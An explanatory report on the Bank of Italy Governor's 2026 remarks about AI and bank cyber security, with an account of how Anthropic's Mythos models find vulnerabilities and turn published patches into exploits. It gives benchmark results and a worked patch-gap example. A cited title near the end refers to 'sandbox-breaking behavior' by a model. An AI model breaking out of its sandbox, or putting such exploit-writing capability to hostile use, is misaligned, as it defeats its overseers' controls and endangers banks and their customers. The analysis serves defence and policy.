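# Bank of Italy Governor Panetta's May 2026 speech on AI developers and bank security

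## The Bank of Italy, its Governor's annual speech and Anthropic's Mythos

On 29 May 2026 Fabio Panetta, the Governor of the Bank of Italy, said in his annual speech that the central bank was in contact with leading AI developers about the security of banks' computer systems. It had also opened talks on the subject with national authorities, financial firms and their IT suppliers. Panetta did not name any developers or models. In *Bank of Italy talking to AI firms over security risks for banks*, published the same day, the Reuters journalist Valentina Za (2026) linked his remarks to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

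### The Concluding Remarks

At the end of each May, the Governor presents the Bank of Italy's Annual Report and gives his own accompanying speech, the Concluding Remarks (*Considerazioni finali*). In *Presentazione dei volumi La Banca d'Italia e l'economia*, the economist Pierluigi Ciocca (2020) credits the idea for the speech to Luigi Einaudi, who was Governor just after the Second World War and later President of the Republic, and who wrote his own remarks. Ciocca co-edited the speeches from 1947 to 2019, which fill six volumes and 3,274 pages.

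The speech grew out of a meeting of the Bank of Italy's shareholders, and in 1946 the Governor's report was formally a report to them. In the Italian original of the 2026 speech, Banca d'Italia's *Considerazioni finali del Governatore* (2026), Panetta still greets the shareholders (*Signori Partecipanti*), while the English version has only "Ladies and Gentlemen". The shareholders now approve the accounts at a separate meeting, held on 31 March in 2026, so the May speech is free to deal with the economy, and its audience is correspondingly wide. Business24's *Il giorno di Visco platea gremita per le considerazioni finali* (2023) described a hall full of bankers, trade unionists and industrialists, with many journalists, before the 2023 speech. In 2026 the bank also streamed the speech live.

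Investors listen because the Governor sits on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area. In the official English text, Banca d'Italia's *The Governor's Concluding Remarks* (2026), Panetta hinted at higher rates. With war in the Persian Gulf pushing up energy prices, he said that the outlook "seems to call for a recalibration" of monetary policy, and that the Council would decide in June.

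Banks have a more direct reason to listen, because the Governor heads the institution that supervises and inspects many of them. In 2026 Panetta told them that smaller banks still lagged in profitability, and that the state guarantees behind more than a fifth of loans to firms should be scaled back to their original purpose. The government, by contrast, is free to ignore the Governor's outside opinion on its budget, schools and energy policy, and often has. Ciocca writes that the three Governors before Panetta proposed remedies for Italy's stagnation and that the country largely disregarded them.

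The opinion carries weight partly because the Bank of Italy is independent. Its statute bars its decision-makers from seeking or accepting instructions from anyone, public or private, according to the IMF's *Technical Note on Banking Regulation and Supervision of Less Significant Institutions* (2026). Although 100 of its 175 shareholders are banks, the board that the shareholders nominate has no say in how it performs its public functions, including supervision.

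### What the Bank of Italy supervises and what it runs

Since 2014, the ECB and the Bank of Italy have shared the supervision of Italian banks. The ECB directly supervises the "significant" ones, working closely with the national authorities. The Bank of Italy directly supervises the "less significant institutions", and the ECB oversees how it does so. The ECB also grants and withdraws licences for every bank, though applications go through the national authority.

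According to the IMF, Italy had 12 significant institutions with assets of €2.53 trillion and 118 less significant ones with €338 billion at the end of March 2025. (The IMF puts the less significant institutions at about 9 per cent of the banking system, but these totals imply about 12 per cent.) Two of the 12 significant institutions are cooperative groups, so the ECB supervises their 179 member banks along with the parent companies, even though many of the members are small and local. The 39 cooperative Raiffeisen banks of South Tyrol stayed outside those groups and remain under the Bank of Italy's supervision.

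The Bank of Italy directly supervises most Italian banks, but these banks hold only a small part of the sector's money. The ECB leads the supervision of the large banks, with the Bank of Italy contributing. The Bank of Italy also supervises payment institutions, electronic-money firms, investment firms and crypto-asset providers, some of them jointly with CONSOB, the Italian markets regulator. It calls all these supervised firms, including banks, "intermediaries". Its supervisors treat a bank's exposure to cyberattack as one part of operational risk, the risk of loss from failed systems, processes or people.

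The bank also oversees payment systems and operates some of them. The IMF's *Technical Note on Cyber Risk Supervision and Oversight* (2026) lists it as one of four central banks that run TARGET Services, the euro area's shared systems for moving cash, securities and collateral. It also operates BI-COMP, an Italian retail payment system, and provides IT services to IVASS, the insurance supervisor. In *Address*, his March speech to the shareholders, Panetta (2026) said that other euro-area central banks had reimbursed about €400 million of the cost of running shared platforms over five years, and that market participants had paid another €180 million in fees.

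CODISE, a business-continuity unit chaired by the Bank of Italy, coordinates the response to operational crises in the Italian financial system, such as cyberattacks. Its members include CONSOB and the major financial operators. The Governor also chairs the committee responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole, which includes the heads of the other financial authorities and of the Treasury.

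The Bank of Italy is therefore a possible victim as well as a supervisor. A flaw in its software could disrupt payments far outside Italy, and the bank has to find and fix such flaws. It has an emergency response team, CERTBI, for this purpose. When the IMF reviewed its arrangements, the bank had no dedicated senior executive in charge of information security. An Operational Risk Committee, made up of the heads of all the directorates, carried out those duties with support from a six-person "contact group". The IMF recommended that the bank keep improving its cyber governance, in part because an overseer should set a higher standard for the entities it oversees. The bank's own payment overseers had already identified room for improvement when they assessed BI-COMP.

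In the same March speech, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, Panetta told shareholders that the bank had already restructured its IT directorate, partly to strengthen its resilience to cyberattack, and that it would need to recruit specialists in cyber security and AI.

### Vulnerability, exploit and patch

Suppose a bank's website lets a customer download her statements. Her browser sends her account number, and the bank's server checks that she has logged in before it returns the file. But the programmer forgot to make the server also check that the account is hers.

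That omission is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break in or cause harm. It does nothing by itself and can sit in the code for years. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses the vulnerability. Here it would be a short program that logs in as one genuine customer, requests each of the other accounts by number and saves the responses. The patch is the software change that removes the vulnerability, in this case a line or two of code to check that the account belongs to the person who has logged in. The exploit keeps working until someone has written, tested and installed the patch. If the bank bought the website from an IT supplier that also sold it to forty other banks, the same program may work against all of them.

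In this example anyone who spots the flaw can guess the exploit. Usually working out the exploit is much harder. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* treats finding a weakness and exploiting it as separate abilities, and an attacker needs both. For example, a flaw in how a program handles memory may be useless to an attacker until they work out which inputs will corrupt that memory in the right way. A "zero-day", a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about, is the worst case for a defender because nobody has started on a patch.

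### Mythos

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company said it had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model had done most of this work without human steering and had also developed many exploits.

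*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic's security researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), describes Mythos as a general-purpose language model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Za's description of it as designed to find flaws in computer code is therefore not quite right. Anthropic attributes the skill to the model's general ability at programming and reasoning. This matters for a bank supervisor because other developers can expect to reach the same skill as their models get better at programming, whereas a purpose-built security tool would be one company's product. Anthropic predicted that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

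That prediction was also its argument for limiting access, since a model that finds flaws for owners to patch will also find them for thieves. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test those safeguards on a less risky model. In May, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the greatest concern in internal testing was Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the components of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack.

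Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it generally. It named eleven partners, nearly all of them technology companies. JPMorganChase was the only bank, and none of the partners was Italian. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, but Anthropic did not name them in its announcement.

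A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, which is a reason to check its claims. In April, outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic described a few vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers had already patched. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known, and promised the details once a fix was in place. Anthropic loosened the restriction over the year, and by October 2026 it was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for its verification programme.

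### From the announcement to the speech

- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, and publishes its researchers' technical assessment.
- Later in April: the British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reports that the model is a step up from its predecessors, in a field where performance was already improving quickly. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* draws attention to a limit in the results: the model could not reliably carry out attacks by itself on well-defended networks.
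- 22 May: a progress report, also headed Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), puts the count at more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, found by the company and about 50 partners. Finding flaws is no longer what holds the work up, Anthropic writes; verifying, disclosing and patching them is.
- 29 May: 52 days after the announcement, Panetta gives the Concluding Remarks in Rome. Za reports the same day that bank supervisors' concerns about AI have recently focused on Mythos.

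## What Panetta said about AI and bank security

The remarks that Za reported take up less than one of the speech's 26 pages, excluding endnotes. They come near the end, in a section headed "Technology and cyber risks", after Panetta discussed bank profits, lending and venture capital.

### The passage, claim by claim

Panetta said higher profits allow Italian banks to invest more in technology. The largest groups spend about as much as their main European peers, while small intermediaries lag behind, with some notable exceptions. He said customers who are not used to apps are easier to exclude and to defraud. Banks also rely on outside suppliers, who in turn rely on a few others, so a local fault can spread widely. He added that cyber incidents had doubled from one three-year period to the next, and that Bank of Italy supervisors had found shortcomings in how firms managed the risk.

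Panetta said AI complicated this further. In Banca d'Italia's English text, he cited news from recent weeks of advanced models that can find vulnerabilities "with unprecedented speed and depth". He gave no figure or test result, and none of the speech's 64 endnotes supports the sentence. His account of the models was, if anything, milder than Anthropic's. He mentioned only finding vulnerabilities, not writing exploits, which Anthropic's own researchers had described that month as their greatest concern about Mythos Preview.

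Panetta went on to say that the same ability can help banks to patch faster and help criminals to attack, particularly where a firm's safeguards are inadequate. Safeguards matter because a criminal with a better tool for finding flaws gains less against a bank that patches within days than against one that takes months. Panetta did not spell this out, but it connects the technology to the demands he made of banks a few lines later.

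Panetta then said, in the remark that made the news, that the Bank of Italy was in contact with the leading global developers. The aim was "properly implementing" new AI models once they became publicly accessible, to protect the Bank's own IT systems and those of Italian intermediaries. The Bank runs payment systems, so it makes sense that he was speaking partly as a prospective user of the models. He did not say which developers he meant, when the contacts had begun, or whether they had led to any agreement.

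Panetta also did not ask for early access. Mythos Preview was still restricted on 29 May, with no general release planned, so the sentence, read literally, concerns later or comparable models that anyone could use. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, had been blunter. The economist Ignazio Angeloni (2026) recalls in *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response* that Bailey had complained more than a month earlier that British banks did not yet have Mythos.

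Panetta said the Bank of Italy had also opened talks in Italy "on these very topics" with national authorities, financial firms and their IT suppliers. The topics concerned the defence of computer systems, a connection missing from some press accounts. He added that the bank was working with European institutions to apply DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, quickly, and that financial firms remain responsible for their systems even when they use suppliers.

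Panetta finished with an appeal to the people who run the banks. He said technology alone would not be enough, and that they had to set up sound controls, make clear who was responsible for what, and draw up plans for stepping in quickly. He also said banks should put adequate resources into infrastructure and staff while profits were strong, but he did not say how much would be adequate or set a deadline. Earlier in the speech, he had blamed the recent troubles of some small banks mainly on weak corporate governance.

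### The Italian original and the English version

The two official texts match in substance but not word for word. The table shows their main phrases beside Za's report, with the Italian translated literally.

| Point | Italian text | English text | Za's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | "has established contacts" with the main global companies in the sector | "is in contact with" the leading global developers | "in touch with" global providers |
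| Aim | "to prepare an appropriate use" of new models | "properly implementing" new models | to ensure new models are "properly implemented" |
| What the models are for | defence of the bank's own systems and those of intermediaries | protection of the bank's own systems and those of Italian intermediaries | not stated |
| Timing | use begins once the models are open to the public | implementation begins once they are "publicly accessible" | contacts come "ahead of the release"; implementation begins once models are "publicly accessible" |
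| Start of the talks at home | "in recent days" | "recently" | "in recent days" |
| Who in a bank must act | *organi di vertice*, the bodies at the top | "executive bodies" | "executive bodies" |
| Bank profits | high | strong | "record" |
| Company or model named | none | none | Anthropic, Mythos |

Banca d'Italia's Italian text includes the word *preparare*, "to prepare", which the English version omits. The word makes clear that the bank is talking to developers now so that it can use the models well later. In the English version, "properly implementing new AI models" could describe almost any AI project, including a customer chatbot. The Italian text also uses *utilizzo*, "use", which suits a tool that the bank would run on its own systems better than "implementing" does.

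The English version also changes the sentence about criminals. It says the new capability "can also be more effectively exploited by cyber criminals", which a reader could take to mean that attackers will benefit more than defenders. In the Italian, Panetta says only that the capability can speed up the correction of weaknesses and can also strengthen what criminals do. Anyone citing him on whether AI favours attack or defence should therefore use the Italian, where he leaves the question open.

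The bank's translators were similarly loose elsewhere, even in the passage that investors read most closely. In the English text, the outlook "seems to call for" a recalibration of monetary policy, while in the Italian it "might require" one (*potrebbe richiedere*). So there is no reason to suspect that anyone toughened the cyber passage on purpose.

### How the press reported it

Za's report consists of an opening sentence and seven short bullet points, and most of it is close to the official texts. Her "ahead of the release" is compatible with "once they become publicly accessible", because the first phrase refers to the timing of the contacts and the second to the timing of the models' use. The Italian supports both. However, her opening sentence has the models going to "the financial sector" rather than the public, which makes it sound as if developers were about to launch a product for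 banks. The report also omits the purpose of the exercise, which is to defend the bank's systems and those of intermediaries, although the headline mentions security risks.

Two of the seven bullets are about Mythos, and neither attributes anything to Panetta. In them, Za gives background that supervisors' concerns had recently focused on the model and that cybersecurity experts thought it could "turbo-charge" attacks on banks. A third bullet paraphrases Panetta's sentence about the contacts but describes the bank as talking to "companies such as Anthropic". Za may have known that Anthropic was one of the companies, or she may have been giving an example of the kind of company he meant. She cites no source for naming Anthropic, and the speech does not show which is right.

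It was reasonable to think that Panetta had Mythos in mind. Days before the speech, Il Sole 24 Ore's *ECB convenes European banks to tackle cyber threat by Claude Mythos* reported that the ECB had called the continent's banks to a meeting on 26 May about the threat from that model. When Panetta spoke on 29 May of news about models that find vulnerabilities, bankers in the audience would have known which news he meant. But he referred to both models and developers in the plural, and his words apply equally well to Anthropic's competitors.

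A week later, Angeloni read the speech as expressing alarm "in the usual veiled language" of central bankers. The language was probably veiled, but it is harder to tell whether Panetta was alarmed, because he also pointed out that the incidents so far had caused no significant losses. Angeloni at least presents this as his own interpretation, while other writers attribute the warning to Panetta as if he had stated it outright.

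The cryptocurrency site Coin Edition most plainly attributed comments about Mythos to Panetta. *Bank of Italy Engaging With Global AI Firms for Safe AI Integration* (2026) says he "raised a key concern in his speech" about the model and used it to show why early contact with developers matters, but he did neither. The article also calls Mythos "forthcoming", although selected organisations had been using it since April. It puts Za's paraphrase of Panetta's remark on responsibility in quotation marks, and slightly changes the meaning: Panetta said that suppliers have "similar" responsibilities to banks (*analoghe* in Italian), but in the invented quotation they bear "the same responsibility". Coin Edition also claimed that the Bank of Italy wanted to influence standards "at the design stage" of AI models, which neither official text supports.

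A summary of CNA's *Bank of Italy engages AI firms and regulators* on the website Feedbagel contains the same misattribution, which credits Panetta with highlighting supervisors' particular concern about Mythos. Za's bullets alternate between the speech and the background, and only some of them end in "Panetta said", so someone condensing them in a hurry would naturally attribute them all to Panetta, the only person named.

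Telecom Live's *How Anthropic's Mythos pushed Bank of Italy to talk with tech companies* presented Mythos as the cause of the "urgent" talks rather than as background. It also reversed the timing: Panetta had spoken of using the models after their public release, but in the article's account the talks aimed to ensure that banks implement them safely before it. A reader would conclude that the Bank of Italy was negotiating early access to restricted models, which goes beyond what Panetta said.

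The Next Web's *Bank of Italy says it is talking to the world's big AI firms* made the opposite mistake and left out security altogether. It reported that the bank had opened talks with Italian lenders "about putting the technology to work". It also said Panetta had made a point of identifying the companies he was speaking to, although he named none. The mistake about the purpose of the talks is understandable, because most of what Panetta said about AI that morning was about putting it to work.

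### The case for adopting AI

Panetta described AI as a force behind American growth and the source of about half of the increase in world goods trade. He acknowledged that a few companies control its development. Five large American firms hold around three quarters of the world's computing capacity. But he argued that in past technological revolutions the biggest gains often went to those who applied a new technology well, whether or not they had invented it. Europe, which lags in building models, could still benefit from using them.

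He thought this was urgent for Italy. Italian output per hour worked in the private sector outside finance has grown by only 6 per cent since the turn of the century, against 13 to 34 per cent in the other large euro-area economies. About 30 per cent of Italian firms now use AI, according to the bank's survey in early 2026, but only around 5 per cent use it intensively. The other users mostly keep to simple tasks, which help individual employees but don't change how the business runs. Eurostat's figure for 2025 is lower, at 16 per cent of firms with ten or more employees, compared with 20 per cent across the EU and 26 per cent in Germany.

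The bank's economists estimate that AI could add 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if firms adopt it slowly, and more than 1 point if it spreads quickly and widely. Labour productivity grew 6 per cent over a quarter of a century, or a little over 0.2 per cent a year, so even slow adoption might roughly double the pace.

The gap between the two scenarios matters because Italy's working-age population is shrinking. In the previous year's speech, Panetta had estimated that GDP would fall by 11 per cent between 2024 and 2040, or about 0.7 per cent a year, if productivity did not grow and employment rates stayed the same. The fast scenario would more than offset that loss, but the slow one would fall far short. The scenario estimates are based on a study that the bank had not yet published, and their range is wide, so they are better read as an argument for speed than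 as a forecast.

As a warning, Panetta cited the 1990s, when Italian firms were slow to adopt information technology and productivity suffered for decades. He said smaller firms now face high initial costs and a shortage of the skills to choose the right tools and reorganise around them. He wanted the state to fund support centres that help firms find suitable applications, buy advanced products itself, and make computing power and data easier to obtain. He also called for stronger venture capital and private equity, the only remedy The Next Web highlighted. In his view, none of this required large sums of public money as long as the policy was consistent.

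This was the speech most Italians heard about. *Panetta* (Marroni, 2026), a long account in Il Sole 24 Ore, Italy's main financial newspaper, covered AI, workers, energy prices and interest rates but did not mention the cyber passage.

### Whether the two messages conflict

Panetta urged firms to adopt AI quickly, and he warned banks that AI could strengthen criminals. These positions are consistent because avoiding AI would not protect a bank from a thief who uses a model to attack its website. As a remedy, Panetta wanted the Bank of Italy and the firms it supervises to use the new models on their own systems.

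The two messages are in tension over suppliers. Most banks that follow the advice on productivity will have to rent AI from outside companies, and only a few companies make the most capable models. Yet in the cyber passage, Panetta warned against many firms depending on a few providers. He did not connect the two points. When he discussed adoption, he mentioned security only in terms of keeping data confidential and sharing it safely. He did not mention that each new AI tool is also new software, with vulnerabilities of its own. This is already a practical question, because according to an endnote, more than half of the firms that use generative AI also use it for purposes such as chatbots, AI agents or writing computer code.

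Firms were to act at once on productivity, whereas the Bank of Italy's plan for defence was to be ready when the new models became public. Criminals will be able to try the models then too, subject to any safeguards the developer has built in, so the plan depends on how much the preparation achieves beforehand. Panetta gave no detail on this.

Small banks find it hardest to adopt AI and secure their systems at the same time. They lag in technology spending, and the people who could help with one task are often the same people who could help with the other. Panetta said banks should spend while profits are high. That advice suits large groups better, since he had just said that profitability remains weaker among less significant institutions.

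In the weeks that followed, he repeated the hopeful message much more often than the warning. *Finance for innovation and artificial intelligence as drivers of development* (Panetta, 2026), his opening remarks to a conference on 2 July, again made the case for rapid adoption and left out cyber risk. This time he did mention Anthropic, in a footnote citing its Claude Opus 4.8 model as an example of progress in AI agents. Even his 15 July speech to the Italian Banking Association, *The economic and financial system amidst uncertainty and innovation* (2026), treats AI mainly as a reason for high share prices and mentions cybersecurity only once, as something in which merged banks might invest more. He gave the subject greater weight in the autumn. On 29 October, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Panetta* quoted him as writing that central banks must pay as much attention to cybersecurity, along with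 technology, data and operational resilience, as to financial markets.

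## How AI that finds software flaws changes the risk to a bank

Most cyberattacks use known vulnerabilities that the victim has not yet patched, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) pointed out in June. A model like Mythos can therefore make a bank less safe without finding new flaws. If it shortens the time between the publication of a patch and the first working exploit, the bank has less time to install the patch.

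### From hidden flaw to installed patch

An honest person who discovers a vulnerability reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write and publish a patch, usually with a short notice about the kind of flaw it fixes. Every bank that uses the software then has to notice the patch, test it with its own systems and install it on each affected machine.

If an attacker finds a software flaw first, it is a zero-day and the bank has no patch to install. If someone reports the flaw privately instead, the bank is safer, but someone else may find the same flaw before the patch is ready. This becomes more likely as more people run similar models over the same code.

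Publishing the patch creates another opening, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software, see what changed and work back to the flaw. Security researchers call a vulnerability at this stage an "N-day", where N is the number of days since its disclosure, and call the time until users install the patch the "patch gap". *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) argues that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch is "a roadmap to the bug".

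With open-source software, a fix can become public before users have a release to install. Firefox's developers add each fix to the browser's public source code first. For the flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied, the release containing the fix came a median of 19 days later.

Working back from a patch to an exploit used to be slow, specialised work. In 2020 the security company Mandiant looked at 25 N-days and found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them. WannaCry, the malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant patch. In 2023 the public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks. A bank that patched every month would have been safe from WannaCry, but not from Citrix Bleed.

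### Why banks patch slowly

A faulty patch can stop a bank's payments, just as an attack can, so some delay is sensible. Axios notes that security teams often have to test patches to avoid crashes, and that many fixes require downtime. Because customers expect to pay by card at any hour, a bank has few good times to switch a system off. DORA also requires it to test and approve system changes in a controlled way.

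Old technology makes the testing harder. The core systems that keep a bank's accounts may be decades old, with many newer programs built around them, and a small change can break something elsewhere. Makers have stopped writing patches for the oldest products, so the patch gap for those products never closes. In July, Punto Informatico's *Modelli AI come Mythos sono un rischio per il sistema finanziario* reported that the ECB had written to the chief executives of 110 banks, telling them to apply patches quickly and to replace technology that its makers no longer support.

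Much of the software is also outside the bank's control. Banks that share an IT supplier's system all have to wait while the supplier tests the patch. In June, the consultancy PwC summarised the ECB's recent findings for Italian bankers at a conference of the banking association ABI, *La resilienza dei servizi digitali per il mercato finanziario* (2026). The ECB found that banks depended heavily on outsourced IT, that their plans for leaving a supplier were still weak, and that they had room to improve in scanning and testing for vulnerabilities. This work comes before patching, since a bank cannot patch software without knowing where it uses it.

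### How fast Mythos turns a patch into an exploit

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much of the attacker's work Mythos Preview could do. They first took 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs code in web pages. Each model received the change to the source code, the component's name, a severity rating and two copies of the program, one with the flaw and one without, but had no internet access. The researchers removed the maintainers' test for the flaw, which would have given away much of the answer.

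The models first had to write an input that crashed only the flawed copy, which proved that they had found the right flaw. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 patches. The first took about 12 minutes, and 13 were done within 40 minutes. The next step was to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file that web code can't access. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of Anthropic's public models in the test, produced two with its safeguards switched off.

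Windows was harder, because Microsoft does not publish its source code and the models had to work from the compiled program. The researchers chose 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, all more recent than the models' training data. Mythos Preview crashed the system using 18 of them. It built complete exploits for eight of them, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. No other model in the test built a complete exploit. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios.

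These exploits are far from enough to rob a bank. The Firefox exploits attacked a single component outside the full browser, and the Windows exploits help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker would still have to choose a target, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But writing the exploit used to be the step that required the rarest expertise.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws in the Windows test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Microsoft based its ratings on what human researchers could do, so a bank that still uses them to decide which patches can wait may be leaving the wrong ones until last.

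### The patching race: a worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that a bank installs every patch 30 days after it is published. If attackers need 45 days to build an exploit, the bank patches 15 days before they finish and is never exposed. If they need 2 days, the bank is exposed for 28 days. The length of exposure is the patching time minus the exploit time, or zero if the bank patches first.

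| Bank installs the patch after | Exploit takes 45 days | Exploit takes 14 days | Exploit takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 15 days exposed | 46 | 58 |
| 30 days | 0 | 16 | 28 |
| 14 days | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 7 days | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When exploits took 45 days, a bank that cut its patching time from 30 days to 7 would have paid for extra staff and accepted a higher risk of crashes without becoming any safer, at least against this kind of attack. When an exploit takes two days, the same cut reduces the bank's exposure from 28 days to 5.

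The last column also shows that exploit times have little further to fall. If attackers need two hours instead of two days to exploit a flaw, a bank that patches in 30 days is exposed for almost 30 days instead of 28. Most of the added exposure came when exploit times fell from weeks to days. Better models will do more to increase the number of flaws that attackers can exploit, and the number of people able to exploit them, than to lengthen the time a bank is exposed to each one.

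Microsoft publishes most of its patches once a month, so a bank that takes 30 days to install them finishes one batch just as the next appears. If attackers can exploit a flaw two days after its patch is released, that bank has an exploitable flaw somewhere in its systems on 28 of every 30 days. A bank that installs patches in seven days is exposed on five of every 30.

Seven days is a demanding target because vulnerabilities in business software usually take many weeks or months to fix, according to Xiao and colleagues. Even Microsoft's automatic update service, their example of fast patching, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of an organisation's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11.

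The example leaves out some factors that increase the risk. It counts exposure from when the bank can first get the patch, but in the Firefox test Mythos Preview had its first exploit 18 days before the patched version came out. Even a bank that installed that version immediately would have been exposed for those 18 days, because fast patching does not help against a zero-day until a patch exists.

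Other factors reduce the risk. Not every flaw leads to an exploit, and Mythos Preview failed to build one for 13 of the 21 Windows flaws. A bank can also protect itself before it patches, for example by disconnecting a vulnerable machine from the internet. Most days on which an attack could work pass without one.

### What outside tests found

People outside Anthropic designed some of the tests that Mythos Preview took, and Cheng and colleagues reported the results of two of them in May. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd created ExploitBench, which uses 41 old flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. The model receives each flaw and its patch, and automatic checks measure how far it gets towards running arbitrary code with V8's defences switched on. Mythos Preview managed to run arbitrary code using 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model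 did so under the standard set-up, although one did twice with the help of special software built around it. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and the benchmark's creators verified the results.

ExploitGym, a larger benchmark led by university researchers, has 898 flaws and allows two hours for each. With the software's extra defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17 per cent) using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. But the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws could be exploited in this way, which would put Mythos Preview's success rate on those at about 27 per cent.

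Both benchmarks give the model a known flaw. Real attacks have many more steps, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a multi-step attack. In an exercise called "The Last Ones", the model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

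AISI then received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, and finished a second network, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI, Project Glasswing's partners had been using the newer version since April, so AISI's first report understated the capability of the model they had.

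These networks were easier targets than a well-run bank. Nobody was defending them, the model started with access to the network, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. The results are more relevant to a small firm with weak monitoring, where an intruder might go unnoticed long enough to complete an attack.

AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, so AISI needs harder tasks to measure the limit of the model's ability.

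Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It was much less sure about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, which is the skill Panetta mentioned. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search for vulnerabilities, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

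The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This is still useful to a bank, whose staff have to check every alarm.

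### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. It was a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, scoring 36.7 per cent against 29.2 per cent on the security company Irregular's benchmark of complete simulated attacks. In its report on the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests.

The company's unreleased models went further. On 27 October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an internal research model had built against some of the world's most widely used software. One took control of a Linux machine without any user action, and two others, against Chrome and Safari, needed one click. These were laboratory tests, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome,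 Safari, Windows* (2026) notes that the reported flaws now have patches. Any bank that has not installed them is in the same position as the bank in the worked example.

Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic tested it on 1,829 vulnerabilities already published by others, and it rediscovered 89.6 per cent of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 per cent. The small difference fits Epoch AI's view that the ability to find flaws is already common among good models. But an unnamed security company told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found.

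In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. By November this had partly happened. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Claude Fable, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model as Mythos with added safeguards. These block exploit writing, among other things. Banks therefore depend partly on how well the safeguards hold and partly on what other developers release. Axios reported as early as June that some open-source models, which developers cannot withdraw once people have downloaded them, were finding flaws about as well as Mythos.

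### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

AI could favor defenders because a software maker can search its own program for flaws before releasing it, so an attacker has to find one that the maker missed. A single patch also protects every customer who installs it. If the number of flaws is limited, defenders with good models should gradually eliminate them.

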